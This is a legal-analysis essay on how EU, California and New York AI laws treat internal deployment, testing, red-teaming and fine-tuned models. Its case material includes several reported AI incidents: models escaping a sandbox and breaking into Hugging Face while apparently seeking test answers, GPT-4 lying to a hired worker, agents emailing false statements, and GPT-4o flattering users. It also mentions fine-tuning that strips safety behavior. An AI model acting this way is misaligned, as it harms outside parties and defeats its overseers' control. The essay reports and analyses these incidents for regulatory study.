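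Applying the Act to a system may achieve little by itself. An internal coding agent, for example, isn't normally high-risk, so few duties would follow. The important duties concern the underlying general-purpose model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. If that model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", its developer must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and other attacks.

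The case for covering internal models is less direct. The Act applies to general-purpose models when a company places them on the market, and it doesn't mention putting them into service. Its definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a literal reading, the Act would not cover a model that never leaves the company.

Pistillo relies on recital 97, under which a company's own model should count as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs software and permissions to do most useful work, so most internal use would meet this condition. Pistillo adds that it would be strange for the Act to cover a company's weaker internal AI but not the general-purpose models that could do the most damage.

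The best argument for the other side is in the same recital, which exempts a company's own model from the duties for models when it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only sorts the company's meeting notes would probably be exempt. It is harder to decide whether a model that writes the code for the next public chatbot is essential, since the company could hire programmers instead but may have come to depend on the model.

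The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, adds that this exception is not available for models with systemic risk. If so, leading developers could rarely use it for their most capable models. But the answers are guidance, and a recital can help explain a law's articles but can't override them. A court could still take the articles literally and decide that a model used only internally isn't on any market.

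The dispute matters less for a model that the developer plans to release, because the duty to assess systemic risk covers the model's whole life, including development. It matters more for a model that a company keeps internal for years or never releases.

### When testing becomes use

Even if the Act covers internal use, a company can argue that its employees are still testing the system. Pistillo reads the testing exemption in Article 2(8) as ending when the company first deploys a system, internally or externally. That is clear in principle but hard to apply, because a deployment can be both use and testing. For example, Anthropic wrote that during late-stage training it deployed versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation", with more and more staff taking them up.

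A company's own documents could influence whether its system counts as being in service under the Act. A system enters service when someone supplies it for its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. A company could describe an internal coding agent as "for evaluation only" while its engineers relied on it every day. A regulator who saw this use would have good reason to conclude that testing had ended, but would first have to learn that the agent existed.

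### Could automated AI research be "scientific research"?

A company whose AI helps to develop better AI might also try to rely on Article 2(6). Anthropic already uses Claude models to help develop new ones. Some of this work looks scientific in the ordinary sense. For example, an AI system might propose a new theory of how models learn, test it in controlled experiments and produce a finding that interests researchers outside the company.

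On Pistillo's reading, work that aims to improve AI capabilities, products or training is product-oriented, so the exclusion for scientific research and development in Article 2(6) wouldn't cover an AI system that does this work. The boundary is unclear for basic research, because a company can adopt a new learning method in its products years after discovering it. Pistillo also raises the possibility that "scientific research and development" refers to scientific projects more broadly, and not to research on AI at all.

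The word "sole" in the Act's exemption for scientific research should prevent most companies from relying on it, however science is defined. A leading developer's best model usually has many uses, and the developer normally intends to sell it or something derived from it.

The article's reference to "AI systems or AI models" may offer a way around this. A company could build a special research system around its general-purpose model and argue that the system exists only for science, even though the model doesn't. Pistillo leaves open whether this would work and notes that another chapter of the same commentary takes a different view. If the argument worked, it would seem to exclude only the research system. The model inside would still have its commercial purposes, and it would be odd if building new software around it could remove it from the Act.

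### The warmer chatbot: a test or ordinary use?

The company's two-week trial of the warmer chatbot would probably not count as testing under the AI Act, even if the company calls it an "A/B test". Under the Act, users in both groups are using a product already on the market, so Article 2(8) no longer applies. Article 60 doesn't apply either, because the chatbot isn't high-risk and the article concerns tests before release.

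The company therefore doesn't need a testing plan, a regulator's approval or anyone's consent under Articles 60 and 61. The table compares this trial with three variations.

| Trial | Likely status | Do the approval and consent rules of Articles 60 and 61 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers compare the two tones on invented chats before release | Development under Article 2(8) | No |
| A random half of the released chatbot's users get the warmer version | Ordinary use | No |
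| A company tries a new recruitment tool on real applicants before release | Real-world testing of a high-risk system | Yes |
| A random half of employers get a new version of a released recruitment tool | Ordinary use, unless the change is large enough to require a fresh assessment | Probably not |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile from an applicant's point of view. Before the tool's release, applicants can refuse to take part or withdraw later. After it, the company can experiment on them without asking for consent under these articles, although the risk of an unfair rejection may be the same. The justification under the Act is that a released high-risk tool has to meet the Act's safety requirements, which an unfinished one may not. This is reasonable as long as the new version is as safe as the old one, but the company may be running the test partly to find out whether it is.

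The chatbot's users keep the protections that apply to released products. The company must make sure they know they are talking to an AI. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make informed decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A slightly warmer tone is unlikely to meet that description.

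## Evaluation and red-teaming as legal categories

Unlike the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) expressly covers internal use of powerful AI models, but it makes exceptions for evaluation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than a set amount of computing power. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

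### What California means by "deploy"

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The law makes an exception for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. Sharing a model with a testing firm for evaluation therefore doesn't count as deployment, and neither does daily use by the developer's own staff.

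Most of the law's duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model could do this, for instance, through a cyberattack that no human supervises.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | No later than deployment |
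| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | Before and after deployment, including internal use |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, whether or not the model is deployed |
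| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |

Only the transparency report depends on deployment, but it is the main public document about a particular model. The summaries of risk assessments about internal use are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish those assessments, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of that requirement among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. A developer that describes an outside release as an evaluation still has duties under SB 53, but it can delay telling the public about the model.

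The exception for evaluation makes practical sense because a large developer's transparency report must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing the model. If giving evaluators the model counted as deployment, the developer would have to publish the report before the evaluators had started work.

### How far "early testing" can stretch

A developer could open an "early testing" program to a million customers, ask them for feedback, and claim that the program's primary purpose was evaluation. SB 53 doesn't limit the number of testers or the length of the test, and it doesn't stop the developer from charging testers. A court applying a functional test would probably look at what the customers did. If most of them used the model to write emails and ignored the feedback form, evaluation was hardly the primary purpose. But the definition doesn't specify whose purpose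 counts, and the developer may intend to evaluate the model even if its customers only want to use it.

A similar question came up with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to a handpicked group of technology and security companies because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Some partners had already been using it for several weeks under what Anthropic called "a limited research access program". The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this earlier access probably triggered a promise in Anthropic's safety policy to publish a discussion of risks when it "publicly" deployed a much more capable model. The policy didn't define public deployment.

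The same facts matter under SB 53, though the post isn't about that law. A report published with the announcement on 7 April was on time if the partners were mainly evaluating Mythos, but if they were mainly securing their own software, deployment began weeks earlier. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company that uses a model to look for flaws in its code also learns how good the model is at finding them.

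The law firm CMS suggests in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that Anthropic could probably rely on the EU AI Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This reading seems generous if any partner received the model in the EU, because supplying it there may already count as placing it on the market.

SB 53 can also make a company's own wording legally binding, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misbehaving models once a model posed a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the model had reached that level without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were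 necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, though it admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified this before the release. That seems reasonable, because the rule constrains a company much less if the company can decide afterwards what its framework means.

### Deception during a test

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

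1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

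The last kind is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, and it counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Safety researchers often build situations that give a model a reason to deceive them, to find out whether it will. If developers had to report every such deception, the state would receive many reports of staged events, and developers might run fewer of these tests.

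The word "context" allows a broader reading. Suppose a developer gives a model an invented secret to hide, and during the test the model also disables a real monitoring system, which the developer hadn't planned. The developer could argue that this happened in the context of the evaluation. A narrower reading would exclude only the deception that the test was meant to provoke. That seems closer to the purpose of the exception, because the developer staged only that deception.

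### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI thinks the models were looking for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

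SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, apparently because there were no reports of injuries or of damage approaching $1 billion, and the models seem to have broken through OpenAI's controls without deceiving anyone at the company. One could argue that exploiting a hidden flaw is a "deceptive technique", but that isn't a natural reading of the term. KQED's explanation relies partly on the law's exclusion of evaluations, but that exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking, so the exclusion doesn't clearly apply.

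The legislature had widened this gap. Lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. They also left out duties from SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, that would have required safety measures before training began, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that, under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called its failure to cover the break-in a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the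 first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines "deploy" and critical safety incidents in the same words as SB 53, including both exceptions for evaluation.

Under the original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), using a model counted as deploying it, even if the developer gave it to no one else, but training and evaluation did not count. A company whose engineers used a new model to write code for its products would have had to publish a safety protocol first, so it would have had good reason to call the work an evaluation.

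The original list of incidents had no exception for evaluations. It included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. Some staged tests in which nothing left the laboratory might also have qualified, which is a fair argument for some kind of exception.

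New York's law still differs from California's in a few ways. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that developers in New York have 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days, and that penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. New York also prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Because the prohibition covers developing a model, a company can't avoid filing by describing its work as a test.

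New York's RAISE Act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. The act doesn't define academic research, and SB 53 has no such exemption. The exemption depends on who does the work as well as what the work is, so a company that runs the same experiment isn't exempt and, on a literal reading, a university in New Jersey isn't either. University research usually gets more oversight than company research under the Common Rule but less under the RAISE Act, though few universities could afford to train a model large enough for the act's exemption to matter.

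California and New York mostly let developers decide whether a release is an evaluation. A similar Illinois law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, so it could compare the company's label for a program with what the participants did.

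### Red-teaming as a duty

Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation, and some laws have required it by name. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. It defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

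The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, described red-teaming more loosely in its voluntary 2024 guidance on generative AI. NIST called it an evolving practice that can happen before or after release, and its description included exercises by experts, members of the public and AI systems.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document "adversarial testing", which the Act doesn't define. An annex on technical documentation gives red-teaming as an example.

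| Text | What counts | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Structured testing for flaws, often with the developer | Certain companies had to report results, until the order's revocation |
| NIST guidance of 2024 | An evolving practice, with many kinds of tester | None by itself |
| EU AI Act | "Adversarial testing", undefined | Developers of models with systemic risk must do it and document it |

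None of these texts specifies how much effort a red team must make. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, subject and whether they defined harm. Two exercises that test the same system for the same danger could therefore be very different.

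Feffer and colleagues then measured how much the instructions matter. They adapted instructions from five real exercises to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. An AI attacker used these to make 22,500 attempts against five models. It succeeded more often when the instructions named the danger very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between. Instructions with examples were associated with more successes, and those with explicit definitions of harm with fewer. Human red-teamers might respond differently, but a company could apparently choose instructions that make its results more reassuring and still truthfully report that it had red-teamed its model. A duty to document adversarial testing is therefore much more useful if the documents must include the instructions.

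### Red-teaming as a defense

Red-teaming can also protect a company from liability. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company can defend itself against a claim by showing that it discovered the violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defense to companies that found a violation this way, fixed it, and followed a recognized risk-management framework. The Colorado law left the definition of "red teaming" to NIST.

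These defenses give companies a reason to look for problems they might otherwise prefer not to know about. They also give companies a reason to describe an accidental discovery as the result of red-teaming, which NIST's broad description of the term makes fairly easy.

### The same work by an outsider

A researcher who enters the same prompts as an official red team can break the developer's rules if they don't have its permission. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit users from bypassing its safety measures. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in 2025, prohibits deliberately bypassing its safeguards to produce harmful output "without prior authorization". The usual penalty is losing the account, which can end a research project.

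Computer-access law is a less likely but more serious threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. In 2021 the Supreme Court read a related part of the act narrowly, in a case about a police officer who was entitled to use a database but searched it for an improper reason. That ruling made it less likely that breaking a website's terms is a crime. A researcher who comes back under another name after the company has banned them faces a greater risk.

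The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. Its policy covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". Someone who shows that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women has found a flaw, but perhaps not a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

Copyright law also complicates this work because it prohibits bypassing technical locks on software. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused researchers' request for an exemption to study bias and similar problems in generative AI. The Register of Copyrights had advised that an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties, which came from AI companies' control of their own platforms, not from the law on technical locks. This suggests that clever prompts often don't break that law, but it left researchers dependent on the companies'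 terms.

In March 2024 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that companies offer a "safe harbor" by promising not to sue people who test models in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. Companies would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts, perhaps with universities or other independent bodies vetting applicants. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be red-teaming, and the prompts might look the same. Vetting would remove much of this risk, but it would also exclude some capable people with no institution behind them.

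OpenAI and Anthropic protect good-faith researchers who report conventional security holes, and both have run organized programs that paid outsiders to find ways around their models' safeguards. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models and not to take legal action over testing that meets certain conditions.

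### People who didn't know they were in a test

An evaluation can involve people who never agreed to it. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model misled a hired online worker into helping it by claiming to have a vision impairment.

The Common Rule probably did not protect the worker, because the evaluators were a private nonprofit group working with OpenAI. Even with a federal grant, they could have argued that the worker wasn't a human subject. Although they interacted with the worker through the model, and the worker was deceived, they wanted information about the model's ability to deceive rather than about the worker. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, by contrast, the researchers measured whether people changed their minds, which is plainly information about those people.

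Other evaluations have reached many more strangers. In the AI Village, a project by the nonprofit Sage, AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue open-ended goals while the public watches. During 2025 the agents sent roughly 300 emails to charities and games journalists, many of them containing false statements. At Christmas, an agent told to perform random acts of kindness infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him an unrequested thank-you message. Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

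The main US law on spam covers commercial messages, so it does little about a thank-you note. If an organization in the EU ran such a test, the GDPR could apply, and the organization would then need a legal basis for using people's addresses. The AI Act's consent rules for real-world testing would not usually apply, because they cover only high-risk systems. The recipients mostly had to rely on the organizers to stop when people complained.

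Hugging Face was in a stronger position than any of these people. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would likely be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the act mostly punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. Hugging Face could still try to sue OpenAI for negligence. The worker and the email recipients could try too, but they would have much less damage to show.

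## Fine-tuning and the question of when a model becomes a new one

Most duties under the EU's AI Act and the American laws on frontier AI apply to a particular model, but developers often keep training a model after release, and other companies download and fine-tune it. Whether the modified model is covered by the existing paperwork or needs its own depends on whether it legally counts as a new model.

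If every change to a model created a new one, a company that corrected a chatbot's spelling would have to document the whole model again. But if no change did, a company could get a harmless model through the checks and then make it dangerous. Whether a changed model counts as new also affects who is responsible for it. The original developer can hardly vouch for everything other people do to its model, and those people may know little about how the developer built it.

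In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) compare a modified model to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after its owners have replaced every part. They conclude that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one, so somebody has to choose the point.

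Under the AI Act, a high-risk AI system counts as new after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A different company that makes such a change may become the system's new provider, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A company can also become the provider by repurposing an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

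This definition doesn't work well for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. A recital of the Act says that companies can fine-tune such models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when a fine-tuned model counts as new.

### The EU's one-third threshold

The European Commission filled this gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) that went into training the original.

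Developers often keep that figure secret. A modifier that can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead:

- If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵.
- Otherwise it is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission usually treats a model above 10²³ as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video.

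The main threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute because larger models take more compute to modify. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves P the same, so P cancels out of the ratio between the modifier's compute and the original developer's. Using a third of the original compute therefore means training on about a third as much text, whatever the model's size.

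A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the other duties for such models. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently cross the threshold.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that it is less clear who is responsible for a smaller change. For models with systemic risk, the Commission thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risks, which suggests that the developer should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones. For other models, perhaps nobody has to document a small change, although a company that builds the modified model into a product still has any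 duties that apply to the product.

Companies could also dispute who modified a model. A start-up that fine-tunes a model through the developer's API supplies the data but never holds the weights. The Commission considers control of the weights a potentially important factor, so the developer might count as the modifier.

### When the original developer keeps training

The one-third threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities, and everything the developer later does to the model belongs to the same lifecycle. Further training by the developer therefore doesn't create a new model, however much compute it uses.

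In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission says that developers often change a released model considerably and market the result under a new name. It found no good way to separate important changes from unimportant ones, so for now it treats all versions that one developer derives from one pre-training run as the same model. A release advertised as a "new model" may therefore count as the same model as an earlier release under the AI Act. Outsiders often can't tell whether it does, because they may need unpublished details of the training.

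A developer still has to update its documentation and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. But developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission accepts that this grace period can also cover a version released today if it comes from one of those models. This gives developers some reason to keep building on an old model, though competition from better models is probably a much stronger reason not to.

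An earlier, stricter draft would have treated the original developer's own modifications as a distinct model once they used about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final text applies a compute threshold only to other companies, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes.

The Commission dates the guidelines 18 July 2025 and does not appear to have revised them in 2026, although Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for them. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the rules. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

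### Cumulative counting in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards it for good results. A developer can't stay below the threshold by calling this stage "product tuning". New York's RAISE Act will count operations the same way.

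The EU also adds up compute from different stages when it applies its 10²⁵ threshold, and it specifies in more detail what counts. Developers must include the compute they use to generate private synthetic data, even for samples they discard. They can leave out evaluation and red-teaming because these only diagnose the model. But if a developer later trains the model on red-team transcripts, the compute that produced them should probably count, because it helped improve the model.

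Fine-tuning can also make a new transparency report necessary. SB 53 requires one when a developer deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's act has the same rule.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to require a report. One developer might use any rise in its model's scores on dangerous tasks as its threshold, while another might use a new version number. The second choice would let the developer's marketing department influence when the public gets a report.

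The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users came before SB 53, but it shows how hard the phrase "substantially modified" could be to apply. OpenAI called it an update, and it changed how the model treated people without obviously making it more capable. If a developer made a similar change to a frontier model now, it could argue that the change wasn't substantial because flattery has little to do with catastrophic risk. A critic could answer that the change was substantial because the company had to withdraw it within days.

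### Two worked examples

In the first example, someone fine-tunes a model with 5 × 10²¹ operations after its developer trained it with 3 × 10²⁴. In the second, someone adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning to a model whose pre-training took 9 × 10²⁵.

| | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute as a share of the original | 0.17% | 22% |
| EU: the original developer makes the change | Same model | Same model |
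| EU: another company makes it and knows the original compute | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| EU: another company makes it and can't know or estimate the original compute | Not a provider | Provider |
| California: total compute | About 3 × 10²⁴; not a frontier model | 1.1 × 10²⁶; a frontier model |

The fine-tuning is far below every threshold. A third of the original compute is 10²⁴ operations, 200 times what the modifier used, and even the fallback threshold is more than six times what the modifier used. Under the Commission's earlier draft, though, the same fine-tuning would have created a distinct model if the original developer had done it.

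In the EU, another company could do this reinforcement learning with twice the compute that creates a presumption of systemic risk and still not become a provider, because training the original model took so much compute. If the company couldn't know or estimate that amount, it would have to use the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴. Its compute would be about six times that threshold, so the same work would give it all the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk.

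Under California's law, pre-training alone leaves the model just short of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and reinforcement learning pushes it past. A developer that planned both stages from the start would be a frontier developer before reaching the threshold, because the definition also covers compute that a developer intends to use. Another company that did only the reinforcement learning probably wouldn't be a frontier developer, since the definition refers to the compute that a developer uses itself.

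The total also depends on what the developer counts. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to generate attempts for grading, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether this is part of training. If half of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations went into these attempts and the developer left them out, the total would be exactly 10²⁶ and the law wouldn't apply, because the total must exceed that number. These operations would probably count under the EU's guidelines. The guidelines also allow estimates to be off by 30%, three times the 10% by which this model exceeds California's threshold.

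### What compute misses

Researchers repeatedly found in 2025 and 2026 that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behavior, such as refusing to help with dangerous requests. In some experiments, training a model on a narrow task like writing insecure code also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

This takes very little compute. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 3 million tokens, enough for several thousand short examples, needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a millionth of what a modifier would need to reach the one-third threshold in the first example. Conversely, a company could use an enormous amount of compute to train a model on more of the same kind of text and get only slightly better answers.

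Pacchiardi and colleagues consider measuring the change in behavior directly. One method is to score the original and the altered model on several broad abilities, then add up the differences. If the original scores 5, 4, 6 and 3 on four abilities and the altered model scores 5, 5, 6 and 5, the distance between them is 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The altered model would count as new if this distance exceeded a chosen threshold.

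Another method is to give both models the same multiple-choice questions and measure how often they agree, correcting for chance agreement. This can detect narrower changes, but the result depends heavily on the questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare broad abilities, because the Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform.

However, the method Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer could miss the most worrying case. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may be as able as it was before, in which case the distance is zero. They recognize that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, and they suggest measuring tendencies too, but leave the details to future work. Regulators would still have to decide how much change is too much, which is a policy choice.

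### The defense of a simple number

The Commission wanted tests that are easy to apply. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they can test a model's behavior only once the model exists. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a red-teaming result, which can depend on how the company words its instructions. A Commission spokesperson told reporters that many European businesses only modify existing models and should not face undue burdens for small changes, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

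Using compute to decide who must document training data makes sense, since more training usually involves more data. It makes less sense for safety duties, because ten minutes of fine-tuning can affect a model's safety more than a month of fine-tuning.

The guidelines leave some room to deal with this, because they treat compute only as an indication of whether a modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could therefore argue that whoever removed a powerful model's safeguards with a small fine-tune became a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and a company that had relied on this would have a fair complaint.

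It might not help much anyway, because someone who strips a model of its safeguards and posts it online anonymously is unlikely to send the Commission a risk assessment. It seems more useful to expect the original developer to consider, before releasing the weights, how easily others could remove the safeguards.

### Changes approved in advance

US medical-device law has another way to handle repeated changes. Software that counts as a medical device often needs FDA authorization before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer normally has to apply again if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer of a model that improves with new data could therefore have to apply repeatedly.

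In late 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the approved plan.

Suppose a company sells software that finds possible tumors in lung scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on scans from new hospitals if the new version finds at least 95% of the tumors in a fixed test set, with no more false alarms than before. A version that finds 93% can't go on sale under the plan, even if the company calls it an "update". The same is true of a version that also looks for broken ribs, however well it works, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

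The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and included in its original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether developers of general-purpose models could do something similar by predicting the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behavior. They knew of no technique for doing this and doubted one would appear soon.

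A change control plan relies less on prediction, because the manufacturer tests each new version against limits it has already agreed on with the FDA. This suits a tumor detector, which performs one task and gives answers that doctors can check. A chatbot developer could set similar limits for a few known dangers, such as help with making weapons, and repeat the tests after every round of fine-tuning. But it would be much harder to list in advance everything else that might go wrong, such as the flattery in GPT-4o.

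## Product-safety law: "intended use", "beta" and "test"

A company can agree on a change plan with the FDA only if its product is a medical device, which depends largely on what the company intends the product to do. Much of product-safety law starts from the maker's purpose, so how the maker describes a product can decide which rules apply. That description matters less when the product plainly does something else, or once it has injured someone.

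### What a maker intends

Under US law, a flat wooden stick is a medical device if a company sells it to doctors for holding down patients' tongues, but not if the company sells it for stirring coffee.

Under FDA regulations, intended use means objective intent, which the agency can infer from a company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it. A statement about intended use in the terms of use is therefore evidence of that intent, but it isn't conclusive.

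In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to disease, and some software that advises clinicians. The FDA revised its guidance on these two kinds in January 2026 without asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The FDA commissioner said the changes would promote innovation in AI, although neither guidance document specifically mentions AI.

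A few words in a company's claims can decide whether the same software counts as a wellness product. According to the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a company can claim that a wellness product helps people relax, manage stress or sleep better, but not that it "helps treat an anxiety disorder". It can say that software for tracking sleep and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", because doctors generally accept that a healthy lifestyle helps.

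The FDA doesn't plan to check whether low-risk wellness products are devices. A product isn't low-risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology that could be dangerous without regulation, such as a laser. These criteria suit gadgets better than chatbots, whose risks include giving terrible advice to a person in crisis. Congress's exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software has no low-risk requirement, so a chatbot that a company really intends only for relaxation could stay outside device law even if it turned out to be harmful.

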